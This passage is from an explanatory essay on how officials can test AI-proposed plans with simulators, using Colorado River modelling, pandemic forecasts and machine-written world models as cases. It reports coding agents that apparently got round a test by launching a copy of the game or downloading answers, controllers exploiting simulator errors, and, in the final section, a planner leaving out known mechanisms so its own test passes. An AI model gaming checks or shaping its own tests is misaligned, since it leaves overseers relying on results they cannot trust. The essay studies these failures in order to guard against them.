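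At this stage the bureau was judging plans that other parties had written, so planning and testing were separate, as an official would want. But the states never reached agreement, so the bureau wrote its own Preferred Alternative, drawing on ideas from the states and tribes. This was the most important plan, and the bureau tested it in its own model. Outsiders could still check some of the work, because the bureau publishes its modelling assumptions and other organisations also use CRSS, as Wheeler, Rosenberg and Schmidt note in *Water Resource Modeling of the Colorado River*.

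The government adopted the Preferred Alternative on 21 August 2026. It sets a framework for decisions through 2036, and the bureau expects to issue detailed rules two years at a time, starting with 2027 and 2028. Nevada sued three days later and asked a judge to set aside both the plan and the environmental impact statement. Arizona joined the case in October, as Duhownik reports in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*. The lower-basin states object that the plan requires no cuts in the upper basin. CRSS can estimate how much water a cut would leave in Lake Mead, but a court has to decide who legally owes that water to whom.

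In December six Colorado River experts, including former federal officials, called for an independent study of the basin's dams. They want it to consider options as drastic as draining Lake Powell, according to HPPR's *Antiquated dams are compounding the Colorado River crisis* (2026). The Preferred Alternative instead treats protecting the existing dams as a basic principle. A simulator's owner may have good reasons to exclude an option, but an outsider can reasonably want someone else to examine that option.

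### How well several teams project interventions

Giving several teams the same question can reduce dependence on a single builder. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. The organisers typically created four scenarios by combining two levels of one uncertain condition, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread. Every team ran its own model under the same four scenarios.

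These projections were hard to score because no scenario came true exactly. A projection could miss because of the scenario's assumptions or because of the model. Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for Informing Pandemic Response under Uncertainty*, tried to separate these two sources of error. They compared each scenario's assumptions with what later happened, then evaluated the models on the scenarios and weeks for which the assumptions had stayed close to reality.

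The scenarios typically stayed close to real outcomes for several months, until unexpected variants made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, a combination of the teams' projections was more reliable than any single model, and its uncertainty ranges contained roughly the share of real outcomes that they should. The combination averaged the teams' probabilities, which preserved their disagreements. For example, if three teams put the chance of overfull hospitals at 10, 20 and 90 percent, this method gives 40 percent, so the third team's high estimate still raises the result.

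These results support using several teams, but they do not show that the teams predicted the effects of interventions correctly, because only one version of the pandemic could be observed. A model could accurately project hospital admissions under the actual vaccination rate and still be wrong about how many more people would have been hospitalized at a lower rate. An official choosing between two plans needs to know that difference.

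Adding more teams would not have helped to anticipate the unexpected variants, because all the teams worked from scenarios that the organisers had specified. Assumptions that stay valid for only a few months cover a small part of a plan meant to last thirty years.

### Shared ancestry among climate models

Separate teams can also inherit errors from one another's work. *Climate Model Genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) arranged climate models in a kind of family tree, based on how similar their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall were. Most models closely resembled their own predecessors, and some resembled models from other institutions with which they shared ideas or code. Norway's NorESM, for example, is based on an American model.

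Sharing code between climate models is sensible, since a model takes years to write and a well-tested component may be better than a new one. But agreement between models that share code is weaker evidence than it appears. If both use the same treatment of clouds, both may be wrong about clouds in the same way.

Knutti and colleagues (2017) later proposed a way to allow for this in *A Climate Model Projection Weighting Scheme Accounting for Performance and Interdependence*. A model gets more weight if it matches observations well and less if other models produce nearly the same results. Suppose three models match the data equally well, but two are exact copies and the third is unrelated. Each copy gets a quarter of the weight and the third model gets half, so the duplicated model no longer counts twice.

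The method has to infer how closely related the models are partly from their results, but two models can also agree because separate teams both got the science right. Weighting also can't make up for a process that every model omits.

### The case for expert builders

The main advantage of a simulator like CRSS is that people can dispute its data and assumptions. A farmer who thinks the model overstates the water available to irrigators can ask which gauge records the modellers used. A state can object to a threshold for Lake Mead and propose a different one. Raising such objections takes expertise that a small irrigation district may not have.

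Experts and their employers are also accountable for their work. Nevada could sue over an environmental impact statement that relies on the bureau's simulations, and an agency that may have to defend its model in court has a strong reason to keep good records. Legal responsibility gives injured parties someone to sue, although it does not ensure that the equations are correct.

Human experts also have no built-in connection to an AI planner, since they did not come out of its training process and cannot see its hidden reasoning to copy it. But the planner may have learned hydrology from papers those experts wrote, and may share their blind spots. Expert builders give the most protection when they know something the planner could not have read, such as what a dam operator has seen in twenty years on the job.

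The experts' work is slow. The 2012 study took nearly three years even though CRSS already existed, and the latest round took more than three years from formal start to decision. Much of that time went into negotiation and legal procedure, and running one more strategy through an existing simulator takes far less effort. An expert-built simulator therefore suits an AI planner that makes many proposals of a familiar kind much better than one whose every proposal needs new equations.

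The bureau had a small version of this problem with its own plan. The Preferred Alternative allows a mid-year adjustment to releases from Lake Powell, but officials were still discussing how it should work when the modellers had to settle their assumptions, so the modellers left it out. The bureau argues that the adjustment would mainly shift water from one year to the next and would keep annual releases within the range it had tested. That sounds reasonable for a modest change in timing, but for a mechanism that nobody understands well, the same kind of argument would replace the test with an expert's guess.

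### Refusing plans outside the modelled range

Supporters of expert-built simulators can answer as in the case of the DNA synthesiser, by saying that officials should refuse any plan, or part of one, that the simulator cannot represent. The bureau's framework contains a rule of this kind. It keeps annual releases from Lake Powell between 5 and 12 million acre-feet and limits shortages for US users in the lower basin to 3 million acre-feet. Before issuing each new set of rules, the bureau must check that their likely effects fall within the range it has already analysed.

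This approach gives the official a clear reason to reject a plan without having to prove it would fail. It also encourages the planner to propose things that people can test, but officials will lose some good plans.

Suppose the planner for the imaginary river basin wants to pay farmers to leave fields unplanted in dry years, and expects this to save 40 million cubic metres of water a year. The simulator has no equation for how farmers respond to payments, but it can represent a fixed cut, so officials could impose a cut of the same size instead. The cities would be just as safe in the simulation, but if enough farmers would have accepted the payments, officials would have forced a loss on people who might have agreed to a deal.

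Officials could instead try the payments in one district for a few seasons and let the hydrologists add an equation based on the results. They would lose time, and a small trial might not show what happens when a whole valley stops planting and the local packing plant closes. If they remove any part of the plan, they need to test it again, because the remaining rules may have relied on that part. For example, a release schedule that counts on voluntary water savings could empty a reservoir if the plan no longer includes those savings.

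When officials refuse a plan, some other policy applies instead. On the Colorado River, the old agreements expired on 1 October 2026 while both large reservoirs were close to record lows, so doing nothing was also risky. Officials should therefore compare an untested plan with what will happen if they refuse it. A plan with one uncertain mechanism may still be better than a familiar policy that fails in most simulated futures.

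A drought can also push the river outside the tested range, even when officials obey every limit. The Final EIS states that the government may have to take emergency measures beyond those it analysed, such as deeper shortages in the lower basin. The bureau did not specify those measures because it considered the conditions that might require them too speculative.

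## Simulators written or learned by machines

Machines can build simple simulators much faster than human experts. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), language models wrote simulators of small games, and all the runs together cost about $2.

A language model can write a simulator as an ordinary computer program. Engineers can train a neural network on recordings to simulate a setting that is hard to describe with equations, such as a busy street. When a plan depends on how people respond to it, modellers can have language models play those people.

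### Programs written by language models

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that acts in an unfamiliar environment and writes a Python program to account for what happens there. The program must also imply that some plan could earn a reward, which gives the agent something to try next. In small grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than systems that learn by trial and error with a neural network. It could also carry its knowledge into a new environment by editing the program.

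A language model can instead act as the simulator itself, when someone describes a situation and asks it what happens next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with WorldCoder, whose finished program runs without calling the language model. Running a plan through thousands of possible futures therefore takes little computation. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), people can also inspect simulators written as code, replay them exactly and check them separately from the model that wrote them. Such programs would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 on the guaranteed-safe AI scale, depending on the audit.

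In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and the records of five matches. The model wrote functions that list the legal moves, work out the next position and detect when the game is over. Software then turned every recorded move into a test of whether the code, given the position and the move, produced the position that came next. When a test failed, the model received the error message and revised the code. The system kept several versions of the code and favoured repairing those that passed many tests or had been repaired few times. It stopped when a version passed every test or the budget ran out.

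The researchers then checked the programs on 10,000 moves from 100 new matches. Gemini wrote correct programs for all five games in which the players can see everything, including backgammon and an invented variant of chess. For four of the five games with hidden information, the programs got at least 98 percent of the new moves right. For the fifth, gin rummy, accuracy stayed below 80 percent after 500 calls to the language model. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's multi-stage scoring was too intricate to capture from a few matches.

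For those figures, the language model could look at the hidden cards after each match. In a stricter version it could not, which is closer to the position of a river modeller who never sees most of the groundwater. In that version, the program for a bargaining game accounted for every observation in the five recorded matches, but only 67 percent of those in new matches.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, also removed the written rules, so a coding agent had to work out 25 puzzle games by playing them. It wrote a Python model of each game, checked the model against everything it had observed so far, and repeatedly simplified the code. It could try a plan in the model before carrying it out, and a helper program stopped the plan as soon as the real game departed from the prediction. The agent fully solved 15 of the games with OpenAI's GPT-5.5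 and 8 with the older GPT-5.4.

In an earlier version of this experiment, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator, and another apparently downloaded material about the game from the web. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes. Anyone who has a machine build a simulator faces the same problem, because a builder with access to the answers can pass the test without modelling anything.

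### Estimating the numbers as well as the structure

Games have exact rules, but the builder of a hospital or river simulator must also estimate quantities from incomplete data. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *G-Sim*, divided this work between a language model and a statistical method. In simplified form, their simulator is a function

next state = F(current state, action; λ, ω)

where λ is the structure and ω the numbers. For the imaginary river basin, λ would settle whether pumping from wells draws water out of the river, and ω how much.

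The language model reads a description of the system and proposes a structure for the simulator, written as code. A calibration method then runs the code many times and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the data. Software summarises the remaining errors in plain language, for example that the simulator overestimates the number of intensive-care patients at weekends. The language model uses this summary to propose a better structure.

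Holt and colleagues tested G-Sim on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital that allocates beds. They measured error as the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's outcomes and the true ones, roughly how far one set would have to move to match the other. The neural networks in the comparison learned from the data alone.

| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
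| G-Sim with Bayesian calibration | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |
| G-Sim with evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| Language model's first program, uncalibrated | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| Transformer network | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Recurrent network | 16.7 | 9.71 | 199 |

The supply-chain results varied so much between runs that G-Sim's lead over the transformer there is uncertain. In the hospital task, the choice of calibration method gave one version of G-Sim about twenty times the error of the other. A simulator with a sensible structure can still be inaccurate if its parameter values are wrong.

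G-Sim could also simulate events missing from its data. The epidemic records contained no lockdowns, but when the researchers modeled one by reducing the infection rate in the code, the simulated epidemic closely followed the true one. In the hospital task, they used G-Sim to choose when to start a lockdown and how many beds to add. The policy they found with it was to add 2,500 beds and start the lockdown on day 15, while the best policy was to add the same number of beds and start on day 10.

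But the "true" epidemic, supply chain and hospital were also simulators written by people, and the language model received a description of each. The results show that a machine can recover textbook mechanisms when it is told what kind of system it is modelling. A real river basin may contain mechanisms that nobody would put in the description. Holt and colleagues also caution that the Bayesian version's estimates of uncertainty about the numbers assume that the structure is right. A simulator that omits private pumps could therefore give a narrow range for next year's storage that excludes the true value.

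### Google's forecasting software

A machine can also search for the program with the best score without being told what structure to use. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google describe a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). It takes a task, a way of scoring answers and, optionally, ideas from scientific papers. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further.

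One task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, from the current week to three weeks ahead. The benchmark was an ensemble coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. The researchers scored both with the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome, so lower is better. Over the 2024/25 season, ERA averaged about 26 and the ensemble 29.

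Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that ERA had an unfair advantage over the CDC teams. Hospitals often correct their figures weeks later. The teams had to work from the first reports, but ERA's forecasts were made after the season and used the corrected figures. Where the latest figure was eventually revised by at most 1 percent, ERA and the ensemble did equally well. Where it was revised by more than a quarter, ERA did 31 percent better. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leaked information explains virtually the whole gain, though they still find it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble.

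Google then entered a substantially revised system in the live competition for the 2025/26 season, where it could not use later corrections. Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases. The good evidence that machine-written software can forecast as well as expert teams therefore comes from this second trial, not the first.

ERA's score, however, depends on how well it predicts admissions under the policies in force at the time. A program could score very well by extending recent trends, with no equation for the effect of closing schools. Such a program would not help an official who is considering closing them.

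### Wrong answers from programs that fit the record

Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, measured how often machine-written simulators give wrong answers to such what-if questions. Language models wrote programs to simulate four processes: a factory, a computer cluster, a pharmacy and loan application processing. The researchers used each program to predict, for example, when a case would finish if one worker were absent for a morning. They took the correct answers from reference simulators that they had checked separately.

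In the loan process, every recorded applicant had taken exactly one day to fill in a form. One program read each applicant's time from the records but used a constant of one day in its calculations. It reproduced the records perfectly, but when an applicant's time was changed to one second, its prediction was a full day too late.

Programs written by two of Anthropic's Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4 percent of their total. Requiring a program to reproduce the recorded history exactly still left 207 wrong answers. Most of the 277 errors concerned changes to the probability that a case takes a given route, because these probabilities had never varied in the records. Six separately generated loan programs gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, 47,253 seconds instead of 207,014. But sixteen programs written by a simple coding agent gave no wrong answers in the main test,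 so how a program is written matters a great deal.

The researchers' own checking tool, Vouch, tests the kind of change each question is about. If the question is about a change in how long an activity takes, Vouch changes the length of the same activity in another case and checks that the results change and that nothing earlier does. Only 5 of the 277 wrong answers passed, but Vouch also rejected 7 percent of the correct ones.

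The programs did much worse when the researchers changed the process itself by adding one worker to a team. About the new process, 47 percent of the programs' answers were wrong. Comparing the programs with the new history would have caught the problem, because none of them reproduced it. A plan for a river basin also changes the process, but officials can't make this comparison before the plan is carried out, because it has no history yet.

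Aguilar Martín found a related failure in games. In one, a tie-break rule decided only 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A model without this rule could pass a test on random games with a perfect score. It was also right about at least 98 percent of the positions that a planner examined, yet a planner that relied on it lost 1.6 games for every one it won. The expected harm follows a simple formula:

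danger = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With r = 0.025, a test of 20 games has a 60 percent chance of never triggering the rule, and a test of 100 games has an 8 percent chance.

A game designer can always generate more games, but a hydrologist has only the years on record. If a mechanism appears in one year out of fifty, and the years are independent, a thirty-year record has a 55 percent chance of containing no example of it.

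More data may not be enough, even when it includes examples of the missing rule. Aguilar Martín showed language models such examples in several ways, but they did not work out the rule. They encoded it correctly when someone wrote it down. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a circular region in which movement freezes. Of 76 machine-written programs, 38 represented the circle as everything on one side of a straight line. Even when given 120 examples and told that the region might have another shape, the language models repaired none of 40 programs.

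Rodionov's agent, by contrast, worked out the rules of many games without instructions. It could choose its next action and see at once when a prediction failed, and it got further with a stronger language model. Machines can evidently infer some mechanisms that nobody has described to them. But someone building a river simulator can't cause a drought to see what the farmers do, so it would be unwise to expect a machine to discover the private pumps from old gauge readings. Someone who knows about the pumps should include them in the description.

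### Neural networks trained on recordings

Some worlds are hard to describe in code. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) limits its claims about code to worlds that a program can describe with symbols, such as positions on a board, and leaves worlds observed as images to learned models. A warehouse robot has to deal with crumpled packaging, reflections and people who step out from behind shelves, and nobody has equations for these.

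The builder of a learned simulator collects recordings of what a camera or other sensor observed, together with the actions that the robot or car took. A neural network then learns to predict the next observation from the earlier ones and the action. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, simplified, the network represents the probability

p(zₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

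where z is the network's internal summary of the situation, o the observation and a the action. To test a controller, engineers feed its chosen action into the network, give the predicted observation back to the controller, and repeat. The controller can crash a hundred times without damaging anything.

What people can inspect in a learned simulator depends on its design. Some networks predict only their own internal summaries, and Wang and colleagues note that information about a hazard may be hard to find there or may have been lost in compression. Others produce video. A viewer would notice a box passing through a wall, but not one sliding a little too easily, and Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can hide physics errors. Networks that predict which parts of a space will be occupied make distances easier to check, but they may miss rare objects. Most learned simulators would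 be at level 1 of the guaranteed-safe AI scale.

*Code World Model* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a coding agent tracks the state of the world in a program and a video network turns that state into images. People could then read the rules that govern events, but not how the network draws them.

In G-Sim's tests, the networks did worst at simulating the hospital, where patients arrive at random and beds run out. They also had no setting for a lockdown. A researcher can simulate one in a program by halving the infection rate, but a network trained without lockdowns has no such number to change.

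### Correct rankings and wrong failure rates

Engineers often judge a learned simulator by whether it ranks controllers in the same order as their real-world performance. A correct ranking is useful, but a simulator can produce one and still give badly wrong estimates of how often each controller fails.

Suppose that three robot controllers fail in 4, 8 and 12 percent of real attempts. The simulator was trained mostly on recordings of ordinary days, so it reproduces only a quarter of the situations that cause failures. In simulation the controllers fail in 1, 2 and 3 percent of attempts. The ranking is right. The correlation between simulated and real failure rates is a perfect 1, as it is whenever

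simulated rate = a + b × real rate

with b greater than zero, because correlation takes no account of a and b. Here a is 0 and b is a quarter.

An engineer who only wants the best of the three controllers would choose correctly. But if the safety specification allows a failure rate of at most 2 percent, two of the controllers would pass in simulation and none would pass in reality.

If the engineers have real trials of the three controllers, they can estimate b and multiply the simulated rates by four. This correction works for a new controller only if the simulator misses the same share of that controller's failures. Suppose a fourth controller moves faster and fails in 16 percent of real attempts, nearly always on wet floors, which the recordings do not contain. It might fail in only 0.5 percent of simulated attempts. The correction would raise this to 2 percent, and the worst controller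 would rank first.

If a planner searches thousands of controllers for the best simulated results, those that benefit from the simulator's lack of wet floors will tend to rank highest.

### Populations played by language models

Neither kind of simulator helps much if the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has recorded. In the imaginary basin, for example, a modeller could write an equation for how many farmers accept payments to leave fields unplanted, but would have to guess its numbers. Instead, the modeller could describe the land, crops and debts of 500 simulated farmers to a language model and ask it to decide as each farmer would. The modeller would then enter the farmers' total water use into the water balance and, the next year, tell each simulated farmer how much water was left and what the neighbours had done.

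The simulated farmers are useful because they can respond to an offer that no real farmer has received. They might also respond in ways the modeller had not thought of, such as taking the payment for poor fields and pumping more water onto good ones. Odd behaviour is easy to spot because people can read the descriptions and the replies. However, they can't see why the language model gave a reply, and the reasons it offers may sound sensible even if real farmers would not act on them.

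Holt and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models used directly as simulators often produce biased or inconsistent sequences of events. Small errors build up over a simulation, and the models have trouble tracking many things that affect one another.

Adding more simulated farmers helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the model's estimate of each farmer's water use has a typical error of 20 percent. If the errors were unrelated, the error in the average of 500 equal farms would be only about 0.9 percent. But all the farmers come from the same language model, which may consistently overestimate how readily people accept money. If σ is the typical error for one farmer, ρ the correlation between the errors of any two and n the number of farmers, then

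variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

With ρ = 0.25, the typical error of the average is about 10 percent, no matter how many farmers the modeller adds. The farmers would disagree enough to look like a real population, but their average could still be far off.

A cautious official could use the simulated farmers to find ways a plan might fail, without trusting their average response. If some of them find a way to collect the payments while using more water, the official can ask real farmers whether that would work.

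### Expert audit of machine-written models

Experts can read a machine-written program, or look at a diagram of it, and check, for example, that evaporation reduces storage, that water does not flow uphill and that a coefficient has a plausible size. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, inspection revealed the straight lines that should have been circles. In one of ERA's tasks, on genetic data, experts read the code and confirmed that nearly all the programs used the methods the researchers had asked for.

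The loan program's error was also visible in its code, which read each applicant's time and then did not use it. A reader would have to follow that one quantity through the whole program to notice this, but asking about an applicant who finishes in one second reveals the error directly.

A missing mechanism is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no faulty line to read. A diagram helps somewhat, because a hydrologist can quickly see that nothing connects the wells to the river, a gap that is easy to overlook in several thousand lines of code. But the hydrologist still has to know that wells affect rivers, and an arrow from farms to a reservoir looks the same whether the coefficient behind it is right or ten times too large. A sensible precaution is for experts to list the mechanisms they expect before they see the model, so that it doesn't influence their list.

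Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested how well a language model can check programs by having Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, judge each one without seeing the question or the answer. It accepted 76 percent of the 6,352 answers, including 160 of the 277 wrong ones, and rejected about 23 percent of the correct ones. When the same model was also given the question and the answer, on a smaller sample, only 0.6 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3.3 percent without them. Reviewers probably also do better with a particular question in mind than with a general request to check the code.

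Another version of the judge could run the program before deciding, but it did so for only 42 percent of the answers and judged the rest by reading. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but the samples were too small for a firm comparison. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* recommends using such judges' verdicts as a gate alongside tests of the program, not as a replacement for them.

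These rates are for a language model, and a hydrologist might do better or worse. To find out, officials could take forty sound river models, put a wrong coefficient in ten, remove a mechanism from another ten, and ask reviewers to identify the faulty ones. If the reviewers found nine of the wrong coefficients but only three of the missing mechanisms, officials would know to rely on the audit more for catching wrong coefficients than for catching missing mechanisms.

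*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write its world model in a formal language that a program called a model checker can analyse. The checker would look for sequences of events that violate a specification and return them to the language model, which would revise the world model. An expert could then examine a few suspicious sequences instead of the whole world model. The paper includes no measurements, and the checker, like any verifier, could search only the events that the world model allows.

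## When the planner builds its own simulator

The AI system that proposed a plan may also write the simulator that tests it. This is probably cheapest, but the system's mistakes about the river can then affect both the plan and the test.

When a planner builds its own simulator, the simulator can make a bad plan look good in three ways. In shared ignorance, the simulator has the same blind spots as the planner, so it misses the same problems. In exploitation, the planner searches for a plan with a high score and drifts towards plans that the simulator overrates. In deliberate shaping, a planner with aims of its own makes the test lenient on purpose. An official who sees only a good simulated result can't tell whether any of these has happened.

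### Groundwater in the river basin

Suppose the planner for the imaginary basin proposes cutting the farmers' deliveries by 10 units of water a year and storing that water for a drought. The cities need 80 units to get through the drought officials are preparing for. The planner's simulator moves 10 units a year from the farms to the reservoirs and shows 100 units saved after ten years, so the plan passes.

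But the farmers have wells. They replace 8 of the 10 lost units by pumping groundwater, and because that groundwater feeds the river, each unit they pump takes half a unit from the river. The true saving is

10 − (8 × ½) = 6 units a year

or 60 units after ten years, which is 20 too few. In general,

saving = years × yearly cut × (1 − r × d)

where r is the share of the cut that farmers replace by pumping and d the share of the pumped water that comes out of the river. Here r is 0.8 and d is 0.5. The planner's simulator contains neither quantity, which has the same effect as setting r × d to zero.

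Officials could run this simulator on ten thousand futures with different rainfall, city growth and drought dates. As long as the reservoirs have room, the plan would add 100 units in each, because the simulator doesn't use any of these variables to calculate the saving. Officials might also simulate some farmers ignoring the cut, so that only 8.5 to 10 units a year reach the reservoirs. The plan would then add 85 to 100 units and still pass every time.

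In a harsher drought that requires 110 units, the plan would fail in the simulator, as it would in reality. Officials would reasonably conclude that the plan can't handle a drought that severe, and the failure would give them no reason to suspect a problem with the wells. The simulator would still give the wrong answer for every drought that requires between 60 and 100 units.

Past data may not reveal the error either. In years of full deliveries the farmers had little reason to pump, so a simulator without wells could reproduce most of the river's history. The plan itself gives them a reason to pump, and their pumping makes the plan fail. This problem is closely related to the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that policies based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) treats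 this as one case of a more general hazard, optimising against an imperfect model.

### Plans that benefit from the simulator's errors

Suppose the planner also considers paying city residents to replace their lawns. This would save 9 units a year, or 90 over ten years, both in the simulator and in reality, without affecting the groundwater. The cut in deliveries saves 100 units in the simulator but only 60 in reality. A planner that picks the highest score will therefore choose the cut, which fails, over the lawn replacement, which works.

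Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitation by a reversal of this kind. A simulator is exploitable if there are two plans, A and B, for which

real value of A > real value of B, but simulated value of B > simulated value of A

A wider search can make matters worse. The planner might look for the districts where a cut would do the least damage to crops, and find some where the harvest barely suffered in past dry years. Those could easily be the districts with the most wells. With no information about the wells, the planner would concentrate the cuts there, where the river gains the least.

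Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration using a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a neural network on them to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network and tested it in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. A setting called temperature controls how random the network's predictions are.

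| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random survives 210 steps on average, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than chance.

Two different errors contributed to such results. One was an omission, like the missing wells. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. In other early trials the monsters could fire, but the controller exploited the network's errors by finding moves that stopped them from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

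Ha and Schmidhuber blame the exploitation partly on gaps in the recordings, which left the network unreliable in situations that random play seldom reached. They also note that the controller could see all of the network's internal state and so could learn to manipulate it. A planner that has written its own simulator is in a similar position.

Raising the temperature made the simulator harder to exploit, but at 1.30 it was so erratic that the controller learned less. Scores varied widely from game to game, so the exact best setting is uncertain. More importantly for officials, Ha and Schmidhuber could compare the settings by playing the real game, whereas nobody can try a thirty-year river plan a hundred times.

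*RENEW* (2026) calls exploitation the "central vulnerability" of training a controller inside a learned model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the opportunity for exploitation nearly always exists. Suppose a planner can adjust its plans by arbitrarily small amounts, and neither the simulator nor reality gives every plan the same value. Then the simulator either ranks all the plans exactly as reality does or ranks at least one pair in the opposite order. Considering only near-optimal plans does not remove the problem.

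The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions, all of which the planner can observe. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and a search may never come across it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also limit how large a reversal can be. Let each step of a plan earn between 0 and 1 point, let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, and let H be the number of steps the planner effectively looks ahead. No pair of plans can then be reversed by more than

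δ × H²

points. For the 360 months of the river plan, H² is 129,600. To keep every reversal below 1 percent of the maximum score, or 3.6 points, δ would have to be below about 1 in 36,000. The simulator without wells comes nowhere near this. It predicts the wrong amount of stored water every year, so δ is close to 1 and the formula gives no useful limit.

Planning less far ahead helps a great deal, because the limit grows with the square of the horizon. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that one trained controller's predicted and actual scores stayed close when it swung up a jointed pendulum. This is probably because the controller predicted only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Officials could partly copy this by reviewing the river plan each year. If they measured the saving after the first year, they would find 6 units instead of 10, and could still change the plan unless its first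 step was irreversible.

Engineers can also keep the planner away from situations that the simulator has little data about. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of simulators for robots, explains that a strict limit throws away useful simulated experience, while a loose one admits situations that the simulator cannot predict. A cut in deliveries larger than any the farmers have experienced would fall outside a strict limit, so officials would again be refusing plans that go beyond the modelled range.

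### Programs and tests by the same language model

Programmers often have a language model write a program and then its tests. The program corresponds to the plan and the tests to the simulator. Researchers can count the errors exactly because they know what the program should do.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models solve programming exercises and kept wrong solutions whose faults were fairly hard to catch. The same models then wrote tests. Tests written after the faulty program caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written independently of it. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

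Hiding the program therefore helped, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. In some cases a model may have misunderstood the exercise in the same way twice, and in others the tests may have tried too few inputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that language models' tests caught at most about 30 percent of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the correct behaviour.

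*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) looks more closely at how a faulty program misleads the model that tests it. Eleven language models wrote tests for 318 methods (small units of code) from real Java projects, working from either a faulty or a corrected version of each method.

| | Tests written from faulty code | Tests written from corrected code |
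|---|---|---|
| Tests that demand the faulty behaviour | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Tests that reveal the fault | 2.98% | 8.51% |

Most of the other tests covered behaviour that the two versions shared. The models that wrote the most useful tests from corrected code also tended to write the most tests that treated the fault as correct when they saw faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that understands code better may also be more easily misled by it. If the same is true of planners, a more capable planner will not necessarily write a better test of its own plan.

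Zhao and colleagues then had each model describe what a method was supposed to do and write the tests from that description alone. On average, these tests revealed the fault in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45. When the model saw both the description and the faulty code, its tests revealed the fault in only 52. Officials should therefore have the simulator written from a description of the basin by a system that has not seen the plan or the reasoning behind it. This would reduce the plan's influence on the test, but the simulator would still omit the wells if the planner wrote the description and did not know about them.

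A planner might also check its simulator with its own tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 series of 20 requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. The agents declared a request finished when their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Requests that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those built on sound code. On average, the agents completed 51 percent of the series.

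The figure rose to 59 percent when an outside checker told the agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and let them try one repair. More specific feedback helped more. In a separate experiment, two of the agents fixed about as many mistakes after one message naming the failed tests as after three rounds of the bare message. Similarly, an official helps the planner much more by saying that farmers will pump groundwater than by saying that the plan looks wrong.

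Language models sometimes test code well. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) examined 29 real faults in existing Python projects. Tests written by language models with access to related material from the project caught 69 percent of the faults, while general-purpose tests written by people caught 17.2 percent. The sample is small, and the people had not written their tests with those faults in mind. Still, the result suggests that a planner could be useful for checking somebody else's simulator even if it judges its own poorly.

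### Lenient tests built on purpose

In all these cases the planner is mistaken. A planner might instead know about the wells and leave them out so that its plan passes. It could do this without elaborate long-term aims. If developers reward a planner whenever its plan passes, training may favour planners that write lenient simulators, much as banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold have a reason to choose models that give lower figures.

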